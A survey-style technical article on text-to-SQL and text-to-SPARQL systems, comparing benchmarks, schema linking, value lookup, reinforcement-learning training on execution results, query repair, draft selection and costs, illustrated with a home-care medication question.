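Parsers trained on examples replaced the patterns. WikiSQL, a 2017 collection of questions and queries, covers single tables and a small part of SQL, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes. Spider, from 2018, has 200 databases in 138 subject areas. Because its test uses databases absent from the training data, according to *Every Step Counts* (2026), a parser can't do well by memorising one schema. BIRD, from 2023, added untidy data. It has 12,751 questions over 95 large databases, according to *ReToolSQL* (2026), and many of the questions depend on how a value is spelled or coded.

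Large language models then made it possible to skip the training. DIN-SQL (2023) prompted GPT-4 in four stages: find the relevant parts of the schema, classify the question by difficulty, write the query and correct it. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) reports that DIN-SQL scored 85.3 percent on Spider. CHASE-SQL (2024) prompted a model in several ways to get varied draft queries, and trained another model to compare them in pairs.

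In an agent, the model decides when to look at a table, try a query or start again, rather than following a fixed order of stages. *Query-Aware Flow Diffusion for Graph-Based RAG with Retrieval Guarantees* (2026) compared the designs, all using GPT-4o, on questions from Spider 2.0, a much harder benchmark built on business databases. An exploring agent solved 21.5 percent of the questions, CHASE-SQL 11.9 percent and DIN-SQL 2.7 percent. Scores have risen a lot since, and general coding agents now beat many purpose-built pipelines. An agent still has to do the same jobs as a pipeline, though.

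### Four wrong queries for one question

The home-care manager's question was "How many clients are on an anti-inflammatory?", and the right answer on 6 December is 2. All four of these queries run without an error message, and all four are wrong:

```sql
-- Takes "anti-inflammatory" for the name of a drug. Result: 0
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT client) FROM medication
WHERE drug = 'anti-inflammatory' AND end_date IS NULL;

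-- Counts prescription rows and ignores the dates. Result: 3
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM medication AS m
JOIN drug AS d ON d.name = m.drug
WHERE d.broader_class = 'anti-inflammatory';

-- Counts current ibuprofen users. Result: 1
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT client) FROM medication
WHERE drug = 'ibuprofen' AND end_date IS NULL;

-- Counts everyone who ever took ibuprofen. Result: 2
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT client) FROM medication
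WHERE drug = 'ibuprofen';
```

The query that returns 3 counts Ben twice, once for the ibuprofen he stopped in October and once for his naproxen. The query that returns 1 leaves him out because he takes naproxen, not ibuprofen. The last query returns the right answer, 2, by accident. It misses Ben's naproxen but counts him for his old ibuprofen. If Cleo starts naproxen tomorrow, the right answer becomes 3, but this query still returns 2.

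### Finding the tables and columns

Schema linking means picking out the tables and columns a question needs. The manager's question needs `client`, `drug` and `end_date` from one table and `name` and `broader_class` from the other. The whole home-care schema fits in the prompt, so linking would only add a chance of error. But one of the company data warehouses in BEAVER, a benchmark of private business data, has 97 tables and 1,530 columns.

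Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnLink*, argue that a linker should above all avoid leaving anything out. If it drops `end_date`, the model has little chance of writing the right query, whereas an irrelevant column only makes the prompt a bit longer. They therefore measured how often each linker kept every column that the gold query uses:

| Linker | Kept every needed column, BIRD | Kept every needed column, Spider 2.0 (SQLite) | Share of kept columns that were needed, BIRD |
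|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings (BGE-M3) | 42% | 35% | 18% |
| Model trained to list the columns (DTS-SQL) | 69% | 36% | 91% |
| Agent that explores the schema (AutoLink) | 98% | 93% | 12% |
| Attention weights, after training (AttnLink-S) | 98% | 91% | 42% |

Similarity does badly because a column can be necessary without resembling the question. Nothing in "How many clients are on an anti-inflammatory?" resembles `end_date`.

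AttnLink, Song and colleagues' own method, gives a model the question and a list of all columns, and asks it to copy out one relevant column name. Before the model writes the name, the program reads the model's attention weights, which are numbers that indicate how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word, and ranks the columns by them. This takes milliseconds, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API don't provide. Filtering the schema this way led to the best or joint best SQL accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

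An exploring agent like AutoLink needs no such access. It can retrieve columns by similarity, query the database to see what they hold, and check whether anything is missing. *AutoLink* (2025) tested the agent with one ability removed at a time and found that losing retrieval did the most harm and losing the final check the least. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) combines three ways of finding columns: a model lists the relevant ones, a model writes a rough query from which the program extracts columns, and a search finds columns whose stored values resemble words in the question. The search would find `broader_class` directly from the word "anti-inflammatory".

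Better linking doesn't automatically produce better SQL. In the ablation of *LitE-SQL* (2025), a small model made full use of the retrieved columns only after training on SQL examples. Linking can also do harm when later stages can't revisit it. In *Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues ran DIN-SQL on BEAVER with a 32-billion-parameter open model. Syntax errors appeared in 22 percent of its queries when they supplied the correct tables, and in 61 percent when the system had to retrieve the tables itself. They attribute the rise to early linking mistakes that the later stages, including correction, carried forward.

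### Looking up how the database stores values

Even with the right columns, the model has to guess what is in them unless it looks. A look at the `drug` table would have prevented the first of the four wrong queries:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT class, broader_class FROM drug;
```

`DISTINCT` matters because two sample rows could easily be warfarin and paracetamol, whose `broader_class` is blank. *Rethinking Schema Linking* (2025) used BIRD to test what to show a model about each column. The model found 82.3 percent of the columns it needed with sample rows, 86.7 percent with sample values from each column, and 90.6 percent with distinct values.

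A fixed sample isn't enough when a column has thousands of values or uses codes. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a "state special school", which the database stores as "SSS". A similarity search won't find that code. The DIVER system splits the question into phrases and investigates each one for up to five rounds. In each round, the model writes a guess, calls one of eight tools and reads the result. For example, one tool lists a column's distinct values and another fetches the column's description. The system then summarizes what it has confirmed in notes for whichever model writes the SQL.

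The notes raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD from 32.1 to 43.0 percent without the hints that come with many BIRD questions, such as how to calculate a rate or what a code means. Those hints raise accuracy even more, but Nan and colleagues point out that their wording often overlaps with the gold query, and real users don't supply them. The team also separated hints about values from hints about SQL functions and found that the function hints helped only when the values were right.

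On Spider, whose data are small and tidy, the same notes slightly lowered the scores of most of the systems tested. With the long version of the notes, DIN-SQL with GPT-4o fell from 82.9 to 79.4 percent. An agent should probably look values up only when the question contains a word it can't interpret.

Newer models also perform worse when they lack knowledge about a database's values, and this happens with other kinds of database too. *AptMQL-Bench* (Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic, 2026) moved BIRD's questions to MongoDB, which stores nested documents instead of tables. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.4 percent without the hints and 70.3 percent with them.

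### Drafting, and training on execution results

The simplest way to draft a query is to give the model the schema and the question and take the first query it writes. Pipelines such as DIN-SQL split the work across several prompts. A newer approach uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's first drafts, rewarding it for queries that return the right result.

For each training question, the model writes a group of queries. A program runs them and gives a reward of 1 to every query whose result matches the gold query's, and 0 to the rest. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), each query then gets a score, its advantage:

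advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes queries with a positive advantage more likely and queries with a negative one less likely. Suppose the group consists of the right query for the manager's question and the four wrong ones. Two of the five return 2, so the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The right query and the query for everyone who ever took ibuprofen both get an advantage of 1.22, so training reinforces them equally.

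In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) measured how often this happens. While training Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, they ran a program that looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. On average it found one for 32.8 percent of the rewarded queries, and the share did not fall as the model improved. In one case the question required a customer's average order total, but the model averaged the prices of single items. The results agreed because the customer had never ordered more than one item at a time.

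*Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem by defining a reward's sensitivity to a type of error as the difference in average reward between queries with the error and queries without it. The paper proves that if the sensitivity is zero, training contains no systematic push against the error. In its simulation, faulty joins that never changed a query's result stayed at their initial rate of 20 percent after 2,000 training steps, while faulty filters, which usually did change the result, fell from 30 percent to 0.4 percent. The error rates were invented, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is in practice.

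Zhu and Choi reduced the reward from 1 to 0.8 when their program found a difference. They also deducted points if the model did not restate and check the domain knowledge it was given. Without that deduction, a model told that "sodium-free" means zero sodium still counted recipes with less than 5. Together, the two changes added 2.8 to 3.8 percentage points.

The training data mattered more. Experts corrected 2,500 of BIRD's training questions and gold queries, and training on those raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Training on the much larger uncorrected set lowered it by about as much. A model trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` properly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it, an error that can make a query count prescriptions instead of clients.

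The finished model scored 93.8 percent on a corrected set of BIRD questions, writing a single draft for each. This is slightly above the human score of 93.0 percent, which was measured on a different part of BIRD. The model had no separate linking, repair or selection stage, although it could run up to five exploratory queries before answering. This is good evidence that training can replace most of a pipeline on databases like BIRD's. It is weaker evidence about other databases, because a related model, trained on the same corrected data but without the changes to the reward, scored 37 percent on the SQLite questions of Spider 2.0.

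### Running the query and repairing it

If the database returns an error message, the model can read it and try again. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 repaired every execution error in this way except timeouts and one undefined column. Retrying did not fix queries that ran but returned the wrong data, because they produced no error message.

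The great majority of wrong queries now run without raising an error. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 3 percent of GPT-4o's wrong queries on BIRD raised one, so feeding error messages back to the model raised accuracy only from 55.9 to 56.7 percent.

Asking the model to review its own query covers more errors but can spoil correct queries. A plain request for review lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 55.0 percent, while a gentler prompt from DIN-SQL raised it to 58.2 percent. But when Hong and colleagues applied the DIN-SQL prompt to the output of a stronger pipeline, accuracy fell from 71.4 to 61.3 percent. A model told to correct a query tends to change it, so review can do more damage when more of the first drafts are already correct.

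Their own system uses fixed rules and a small trained model to look for 12 types of error, such as a missing table. A larger model makes repairs only where they flag an error. The system caught 76 percent of errors, and its published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 15 percent. The repairs raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's drafts to 66.2 percent, while the stronger pipeline's drafts improved less, to 72.3 percent.

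Some checks need no model. The common rule of retrying when a query returns no rows misses the error in the query that looks for a drug called "anti-inflammatory", because a `COUNT` over nothing still returns one row, containing 0. Testing the filter by itself would catch the error, because no row of `medication` has that value under `drug`. An earlier system, SQLENS, includes nine checks of this sort that query only the database. Nair and colleagues calculate that together they catch 45 to 60 percent of the errors of meaning in four systems, in about 30 milliseconds per query. Some of the checks raise many false alarms, so a flag is better treated as a reason to look again than as proof of a mistake. None of them could detect that the manager meant current clients.

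### Choosing among several drafts

When a model drafts a query several times, the drafts often differ. The usual way to choose one is by agreement, also called self-consistency. Google runs all the drafts, groups them by result and takes a query from the largest group (Pourreza and Kubik, 2025, *A new top score*).

If the drafts are the right query and the four wrong ones, their results are 2, 0, 3, 1 and 2. The most common result is 2, so the manager gets the right answer. But of the two queries that return 2, the system may pick the wrong one, which looks for past and present ibuprofen users. That does no harm today, but it will if someone saves the query for a monthly report. Agreement also fails when the drafts share a misreading. If the prompt contained no values from the `drug` table, three of the five drafts might look for a drug called "anti-inflammatory", and the system would return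 0.

In Hong and colleagues' comparison, agreement among drafts raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD from 55.9 to 58.7 percent, more than error messages did. The gain shrinks as models improve. With 16 drafts, Zhu and Choi's trained model went from 93.8 to 94.2 percent on the fully corrected questions, and from 91.4 to 93.0 percent on a version that kept the original, sometimes confusing wording.

The alternative is a selector, a model trained to judge drafts by reading them. It can choose a minority draft, and it might reject a query about ibuprofen when the question is about anti-inflammatories. Pourreza and Kubik, whose team built CHASE-SQL, write that its selector does significantly better than agreement. A selector can be expensive. In Zhu and Choi's tests, a system with a 32-billion-parameter selector got 75.1 percent of questions right at about 38 cents per question, while one with a 7-billion-parameter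 selector got 71.1 percent right at 0.3 cents. The systems differ in other ways too, so the selector may not account for the whole gap.

### The errors that remain

Across error analyses, strong models mostly write SQL that runs, and their errors come mostly from misinterpreting the question. Nair and colleagues cite error counts for four systems on BIRD, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Between 84 and 99 percent of each system's wrong queries contained errors of meaning. The share was highest for CHESS, the most accurate system, at 490 of 497.

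The most common mistake is choosing the wrong rows. *UniQL* (2026) classified Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failures in several SQL dialects. In Microsoft's dialect, 45 percent involved a wrong value or filter, and 21 percent involved faulty logic, such as a missing grouping. The astronomers found that on questions of medium difficulty, their models chose the right columns far more reliably than the right rows. The home-care queries fit this pattern, since all four return a single number and differ only in what they count.

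Other mistakes are easy to miss when reading the SQL. *TAHOE* (2026) gives the example of a query that ends in `LIMIT 1`, so it returns only one winner when several are tied. *SERL-SQL* (2026) describes a query that used the right attribute but left out a condition excluding blanks, which made the result too broad.

*PV-SQL* (2026) classified the failures of six models on BIRD by cause. A third were synthesis errors, where the model left out something the question required. Most of the others came from misunderstanding the database or the question. A language model classified the failures, and its labels matched human judgments in 88 of the 100 cases that people checked. *MCI-SQL* (2026) classified errors by hand and attributed most of them to a poor grasp of business logic, meaning an organisation's own rules for classifying things.

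Zhu and Choi attribute 69 percent of their heavily trained model's remaining failures to ambiguous questions, where the model's interpretation was reasonable but differed from the one behind the gold query. Of the real mistakes, 60 percent were missing filters that the schema called for, such as one on blank values. Leaving out `end_date IS NULL` would be a mistake of this kind.

Small models often write SQL that doesn't run when they query large, unfamiliar databases. In Akbaş and colleagues' BEAVER tests, when the models weren't given the correct tables, fewer than half of the queries ran for three of the four designs. An organisation that runs its own small model can therefore still gain a good deal from error messages.

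### What a query costs

Akbaş and colleagues measured time and energy as well as accuracy, using the same open model on one graphics processor for every design. These are their figures for BEAVER with the correct tables supplied:

| Design | Model calls | Seconds per question | Tokens per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with a fixed example | 1 | 17 | 7,300 | 11.4% |
| One prompt with similar examples (DAIL-SQL) | 1 | 9 | 2,600 | 10.5% |
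| Four stages (DIN-SQL) | 4 or more | 86 | 12,500 | 9.0% |
| Three cooperating agents (MAC-SQL) | 2 to 5 | 59 | 5,400 | 12.7% |

The three agents gained 1.3 points over a single prompt but took more than three times as long. The extra computation helped more on BIRD, where the agents got 53.5 percent correct against 50.7 for DAIL-SQL, using four times as many tokens. When the systems had to find BEAVER's tables themselves, the agents got 3.7 percent right, using 176 seconds and 32 kilojoules per question. The single prompt got 5.0 percent right, using 24 seconds and 6.3 kilojoules. Each correct answer therefore took about 860 kilojoules with the agents and 130 with the single prompt. The model is small and old, and a better one would need fewer attempts, but the extra calls would still take time.

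The agents used five times as much energy as the single prompt, but the difference in price was smaller. Both designs used about 13,800 tokens per question, and OpenAI charges for GPT-5-mini by the token. On that model, a question cost 0.5 cents with the single prompt and 0.7 cents with the agents. Most of the cost came from the amount of schema in the prompt.

In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026) timed a simple agent that lists the tables, reads the schema, checks its query and runs it once. On eight easy BIRD questions, the agent took 6.6 seconds with GPT-4o, 8.4 with Gemini 3 Flash and 12.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. The check was the slowest step for every model, taking 42 to 72 percent of the total time, because a language model did it. Having the database plan the query without running it would catch most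 of the same errors in far less time.

They also estimated the cost of a valid result. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, someone who retries until it works pays C/p on average. This came to 0.4 cents for Gemini 3 Flash, 1.1 for GPT-4o and 3.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. The formula assumes that the user notices every failure, but nobody retries after a silent error.

Training a model costs money upfront but can make each question cheaper to answer. Zhu and Choi's smaller model cost 0.8 cents per question and was more accurate on BIRD than the best open-source pipeline they tested, which ran on GPT-5.2 and cost 5.6 cents. That saves $48 per thousand questions, not counting the cost of training and of the experts who corrected the data. A company with millions of questions could recover those costs, but the home-care service, with perhaps fifty questions a day, would save about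 $2.40 a day.

For very large databases, running a query can take more computing time than writing it. Eizaguirre and colleagues ran one standard business query on two sizes of the same database, and it took 13 times as long on the one with 100 times the data. A wrong query at that scale wastes minutes of computing on a cluster of machines, so it is worth spending a few more seconds checking the query before running it.

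## From a question to a SPARQL query

An agent with free access to a knowledge graph has to turn the user's English into SPARQL, a task called text-to-SPARQL. As in text-to-SQL, the agent finds what the question refers to, drafts a query, runs it and revises it. But a large graph can have thousands of properties, often without clear documentation of how they are used. Choosing the right ones therefore takes more of the effort and causes more of the errors than in text-to-SQL.

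### What makes a graph harder to query

Some graphs identify things by codes instead of readable names. One of them is Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers edit. *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (2025) gives the example of "For which film was Sergei Eisenstein the film editor?", which becomes:

```sparql
SELECT DISTINCT ?film WHERE {
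  ?film wdt:P1040 wd:Q8003 .
  ?film wdt:P31 wd:Q11424 .
}
```

Here `P1040` means "film editor", `Q8003` is Eisenstein, `P31` means "instance of" and `Q11424` is "film". A model can guess a column name like `end_date`, but it must look up a code like `Q8003` or remember it from training. A wrong code, like a misspelled property, causes no error message, and the query returns nothing or facts about something else.

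One graph may also have several properties for roughly the same relation. DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, has both `dbo:literaryGenre` and `dbp:genre`, which cover different but overlapping sets of books. Separate graphs differ even more, so an agent that combines two of them must work out which identifiers in one correspond to those in the other.

Missing data is also harder to notice in a graph. A table has an `end_date` column even if most of its cells are blank, but in the graph `:end` appears only on courses that have ended. Finally, the number of links between two things is often unknown, such as the number of class levels between a drug and "anti-inflammatory".

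### The manager's question, step by step

Suppose an agent has to answer "How many clients are on an anti-inflammatory?" from the home-care graph, with no description of how the graph is organised. It first searches the graph's names for "anti-inflammatory" and finds the class `:AntiInflammatory`. Then it inspects the neighbourhood, meaning the triples around that class:

```sparql
SELECT ?thing ?property
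WHERE { ?thing ?property :AntiInflammatory }
```

The only result is `:NSAID`, linked by `rdfs:subClassOf`. The same query returns ibuprofen and naproxen for `:NSAID`, and two courses of treatment for ibuprofen. The agent then looks at one of these courses, Ada's `:course2`, and finds `:client`, `:drug` and `:start`.

Stopping there would be a mistake. Ada's course has no `:end` triple because she still takes ibuprofen, so an agent that looked only at her course might conclude that the graph doesn't record end dates. It is safer to list the properties of all courses:

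```sparql
SELECT ?property (COUNT(*) AS ?uses)
WHERE { ?course :drug ?drug ; ?property ?value }
GROUP BY ?property
```

This returns `:client`, `:drug` and `:start` with five uses each, and `:end` with one. The agent can now write the query from the first section, which returns 2. The query excludes courses with an end date and follows the path `a/rdfs:subClassOf*` from a drug to its classes.

A simpler pattern, `?drug a :AntiInflammatory`, looks just as reasonable but returns 0, because the graph records both drugs under the narrower class `:NSAID`. An agent might question a 0. It has less reason to question a partial count. Suppose Cleo starts prednisolone on Monday, and staff enter this steroid directly under `:AntiInflammatory`. The right answer becomes 3:

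| Pattern for the drug's class | Result on 6 December | Result after Cleo starts prednisolone |
|---|---|---|
| `?drug a :AntiInflammatory` | 0 | 1 |
| `?drug a/rdfs:subClassOf :AntiInflammatory` | 2 | 2 |
| `?drug a/rdfs:subClassOf* :AntiInflammatory` | 2 | 3 |

Without the path, the query misses every drug recorded under a narrower class. If only the asterisk is missing, the query requires exactly one subclass step, so it finds the NSAIDs but misses prednisolone and any drug two levels down.

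A query that uses the wrong class can miss thousands of answers on a public graph. The system in *MARS* (Srivastava, Vollmers and colleagues, 2026) chose too narrow a class when asked for all Argentine films and returned one film, while the gold query returned 4,088.

### Writing the names first and the codes later

One way to handle codes is to let the model write plain names and have software replace them. Walter and Bast (2026), in *GRISP*, trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to do this. For "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?", it first writes a skeleton like this:

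```
SELECT ?place WHERE {
  "Pulp Fiction"  "director"        ?d .
  ?d              "place of birth"  ?place .
}
```

A search for "Pulp Fiction" returns the 1994 film and an unrelated entry for the common noun. The model picks the film. The program then queries the graph for the properties that film has and offers the model only those, such as director, producer and screenwriter. It does the same for the director before the model chooses "place of birth". If no candidate fits, the program goes back and tries another one. The finished query returns Knoxville.

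Walter and Bast calculated F1 from the answers each query returned. On QALD-10, a set of about 400 questions that includes comparisons and counts, GRISP scored 39.6. Without the checks against the graph, it scored 33.3, and a quarter of the questions ended with an empty result.

An answer that isn't empty may still be wrong. Of the queries that GRISP returned on QALD-10, 46 percent scored zero. Going back to an earlier choice didn't help much either, as the program did so on 113 questions and got 7 right.

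When Walter and Bast gave the system a correct skeleton for each question, its score rose from 39.6 to 86.9. A correct skeleton contains the plain names of the properties as well as the shape of the query, so the hard part is working out which relations the graph uses to express the question. Finding a property's code is comparatively easy once the model has the right name.

### Filtering properties by type

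SPINACH, an agent from 2024, imitates an expert who doesn't know the graph well. It searches for an entity, inspects its properties, tries partial queries and revises them. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) found in a pilot study that SPINACH often puts only the last step of its reasoning into the final query. In the home-care case, the agent might find ibuprofen and naproxen while exploring and then write a query for those two names. The query would correctly return 2, but it would give a wrong answer once a client started a different anti-inflammatory, and it wouldn't show how the agent had chosen the drugs.

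*SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) examined 111 of SPINACH's wrong answers. In 41, the agent had chosen a property that doesn't suit the type of thing it was applied to, such as a property meant for biological species applied to a person. In 37 it had chosen the wrong entity, and in 33 the query had the wrong structure.

Their own agent, SAGA, is designed to prevent the first kind of error. For many properties, Wikidata declares a domain, which is the set of types of thing that may have the property. When SAGA looks up an entity, it hides every property whose declared domain includes none of the entity's types. It keeps properties with no declared domain, since a missing declaration is not evidence that they don't apply. For the novel *The Call of the Wild*, it hid 12 of 24 properties, including some meant for people or countries, and kept "genre".

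With the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, SAGA scored 53.0 on QALD-10 and SPINACH scored 41.6. The gap was smaller on SPINACH's own test set of questions from a forum where Wikidata users ask for help with queries. There SAGA scored 20.6 and SPINACH scored 17.0, although SPINACH got slightly more questions exactly right.

The filter probably does not account for most of the improvement. It removed 26 percent of the candidate facts but 38 percent of the properties that the gold queries use. Zhang and Tsuda attribute this to declarations that are too strict or that follow a different route through the class hierarchy. A filter that compares class names without checking the classes above them repeats the mistake in the home-care example. It would exclude a property declared for anti-inflammatories when the query is about ibuprofen, which the graph records only as an NSAID.

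Removing all of Wikidata's declarations lowered SAGA's average over four test sets only from 48.6 to 46.1, and its score on QALD-10 rose. SAGA also predicts the type of answer before the search begins, which helps it recognise yes/no questions. On LC-QuAD 2.0, a large set of questions made from templates, SAGA's whole advantage over SPINACH came from yes/no questions.

### Starting from worked examples

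Exploring the graph afresh for every question is slow. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025), built mainly for life-science graphs, instead relies on queries that people have already written. It splits a question into simpler ones, retrieves the 20 most similar examples and up to 15 relevant classes for each part, and prompts a model to write the query. A program then checks the query against the schema. In one case, the query requested the label of something whose class has no labels. The program reported this and suggested properties that the class does have, and the model corrected the query. Correction usually takes no more than three rounds.

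The system cost at most one cent per question. On a company's private graph, its fastest version took a median of 2.2 seconds, compared with 59.6 seconds for an exploring agent that had won a 2025 contest. Smeros and colleagues also removed one component at a time, and removing the examples did the most harm.

They also tested it on 224 questions about proteins, cell lines and gene expression, some of which required queries ten times as long as those in the contest. It scored 41 on UniProt, the protein database. The public version covers several life-science graphs held at different institutions, and a federated query can combine data from more than one of them. But the team lists complex federated queries as future work, so the test scores are weak evidence of how well it handles them.

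Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* that SPARQL-LLM came first of eight approaches. With GPT-5.2, it scored 72 on English questions about DBpedia and 85 on English questions about a company graph.

### Inspecting a graph that nobody has documented

Many graphs have no worked examples. *AutoSchema* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) gives an agent four tools for inspecting such a graph while it answers a question. The tools summarise the graph's classes and properties, search for an entity by name, list the facts and short paths around it, and suggest links to other graphs.

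For one question, an agent had to find what the bacterial strain with the identifier "CCM 2634" had in common with another strain. Its search returned a catalogue record with that name, not a strain. The agent listed the facts around the record and found the property that links it to the strain, then the property that gives the strain's phylum. An agent given a prewritten description of the same database tried to follow a link that didn't exist and ran out of steps.

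In a test of 559 biomedical questions using gpt-oss-120b, live inspection scored 20 on questions that ask for a list, while the prewritten descriptions scored 13. Both scores are low, and even with live inspection the agent correctly answered only 26 percent of the questions that have a single short answer. A language model wrote the questions from random fragments of the graphs, so some were unlike anything a biologist would ask, and real questions may be easier.

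Live inspection also makes it quicker to add a new graph. Indexing a chemistry graph took 37 seconds and required no calls to a language model, whereas preparing a description took 28 minutes and about 222,000 tokens. The agent with live inspection answered more of the short-answer questions correctly (39 percent against 27 percent), but this was a single run on 39 questions in total.

### Choosing the property is the bottleneck

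In *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Soru and Oyewale (2026) used one agent to improve another that answered questions about DBpedia. The answering agent had tools for finding entities, listing properties and testing queries. After each round, the other agent read the results and edited the answering agent's prompt, rules and code, producing nine versions.

Accuracy began at 0.20, fell as low as 0.06 and never rose above 0.22. The score for choosing properties never exceeded 0.31, while the scores for modifiers such as `COUNT` and `DISTINCT` stayed between 0.79 and 0.86, so syntax was not the problem. Changing the model made little difference, as six models with the original agent scored between 0.15 and 0.23.

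The two lowest-scoring versions were the only ones without a rule to prefer properties that begin with `dbo:`. DBpedia's editors maintain the `dbo:` properties in an ontology, whereas the `dbp:` properties come straight from Wikipedia's infoboxes. Much of the score thus depended on choosing between two similar properties the same way as the people who wrote the test.

Soru and Oyewale found that some test items penalise queries that are arguably correct. For "How many unique authors have written science fiction novels?", the expected query finds works whose `dbo:literaryGenre` is science fiction and counts their authors, which gives 2,892. The agent used `dbp:genre` instead and got 1,116. Either property is defensible, but the agent correctly put `DISTINCT` inside the count, while the expected query puts it outside and so counts an author of five novels five times. In another attempt, the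 agent also required each work to be a novel, which is closer to the question, but got 0 because few works in DBpedia have that type.

Smeros and colleagues found that 11 of the contest's 100 English DBpedia questions from 2025 had faulty reference queries. For example, the query for "When did the Apollo 11 mission land on the moon?" returns the launch date.

However, faulty items can't explain the whole result. In the 2026 contest, Soru and Oyewale's agent, using a Claude model, scored 32 on the English DBpedia questions, while SPARQL-LLM scored 72. The two systems used different models, but SPARQL-LLM also had the 2025 test questions and their queries as examples. It probably learned from these which properties the contest's queries tend to use. An organisation can provide similar examples for its own graph by collecting queries that its staff have already checked.

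### Walking the graph or writing one query

Some systems find the answer by following links in the graph instead of writing a query for it. Think-on-Graph, from 2024, starts at the entities in the question and has a model choose which links to follow. It keeps only the few most promising paths at each step, and the model answers from the facts gathered once it judges that there are enough. Later systems train a small model to choose the links.

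Walking the graph suits exploration, where the person asking can't say in advance which links matter. If a nurse asks what might explain Ada's bruises, an agent can go from Ada to her courses, then to warfarin and ibuprofen, then to what the graph records about each drug. To write a single query instead, the agent would have to know that route before it started.

Walking the graph works less well for counting. To answer the manager's question, a walker would have to follow every branch from `:AntiInflammatory` down to each client, check every end date and add up the clients. This is feasible with three clients, but with 3,000, a walker that keeps only a few paths at each step discards nearly all the clients it should count. A query engine avoids this problem because it follows every branch and returns the total.

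The query engine also has to be able to finish the query. *Enabling Knowledge Graph Understanding at Scale with the EXplore Your Graphs Engine* (Singh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 618 public SPARQL services. Queries that only listed things worked on up to 94 percent of the services that were running, but some queries that counted things worked on as few as 25 percent. Anyone who needs totals from a large public graph may have to run their own copy.

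Generous scoring can hide how many correct answers a graph-walking system misses. GraphWalker, a later system, reports a score based on the best word overlap between any answer it returned and any correct one, so returning one name from a long list of correct answers can earn full marks. Walter and Bast ran it on 200 questions to be answered from Freebase, a discontinued public graph. It scored 89.1 by its own measure and 42.2 when they compared complete sets of answers. GRISP scored 79.9 on the second measure.

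The two approaches also combine well. MARS, the system that missed the Argentine films, walks the graph to learn how it is organised and then writes one query. At each step it collects patterns such as "Saturday Night Live, creator, ?" instead of individual facts, keeps the 20 most similar to the question, and adds up to ten example values for each. The model then either writes the query or chooses which patterns to follow. On QALD-10's training questions, with the correct entities supplied, this scored 67.9, compared with 52.3 for asking the same model to write a query directly.

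Even so, MARS sometimes found the right facts but returned them in the wrong form. Asked whether more than 100 million people speak Japanese, it returned 128,000,000 instead of "yes", and on some "how many" questions it didn't produce a count.

### The best results on Wikidata

These are F1 scores on five sets of Wikidata questions. GRASP, an earlier agent by Walter and Bast, explores the graph with search and query tools and needs no training. It ran on GPT-4.1, while MARS and SAGA ran on gpt-oss.

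| Test set | GRISP | GRASP | MARS | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebQuestions (mostly simple facts) | **80.4** | 75.4 | | 51.5 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 (made from templates) | **77.5** | | 40.8 | 28.3 |
| QALD-7 (general knowledge) | 45.3 | **76.4** | | 64.9 |
| QALD-10 (general knowledge, harder) | 38.9 | **71.9** | 66.3 | 53.0 |
| SPINACH (from a forum for Wikidata users) | 33.9 | **43.9** | | 20.6 |

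The small trained model does best when it has thousands of similar training questions. It is also faster on these sets, taking 4 to 15 seconds per question against GRASP's 17 to 45. With only a few hundred training questions, as for QALD-10, GRASP, the exploring agent, is far ahead. No system reaches 50 on the forum questions, which are the closest to what working users ask.

Only the GRISP and GRASP columns are directly comparable, because Walter and Bast scored both the same way. When two other teams reran GRASP on QALD-10 with gpt-oss, Srivastava and colleagues got 62.3 and Zhang and Tsuda got 44.0. That gap is larger than many of the differences between systems. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so GRASP would probably score higher with a current model.

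### Memorised identifiers

Wikidata and DBpedia are public, so their identifiers appear in models' training data. In *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025) gave models the names of 200 common Wikidata entities and asked for their identifiers. GPT-4 got 74 percent right for the 39 most used entities and 48 percent for the rest. A model that has memorized the identifiers it needs can write a correct query without looking anything up, which it couldn't do on a private graph.

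In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by testing 11 open models under three conditions on questions from QALD-9-plus, an older set in the same series. With the question alone, the best model, Mistral-Large, got about 6 percent right. When the prompt also supplied every code the query needed, such as `wd:Q40984` for Skype, it got 61 percent. They then replaced the codes with made-up ones, such as `kg:6211`, and removed any mention of Wikidata. The prompt still contained everything the query needed, but accuracy fell to 46 percent. Some of the queries contained the real Wikidata codes, which the models could only have memorized.

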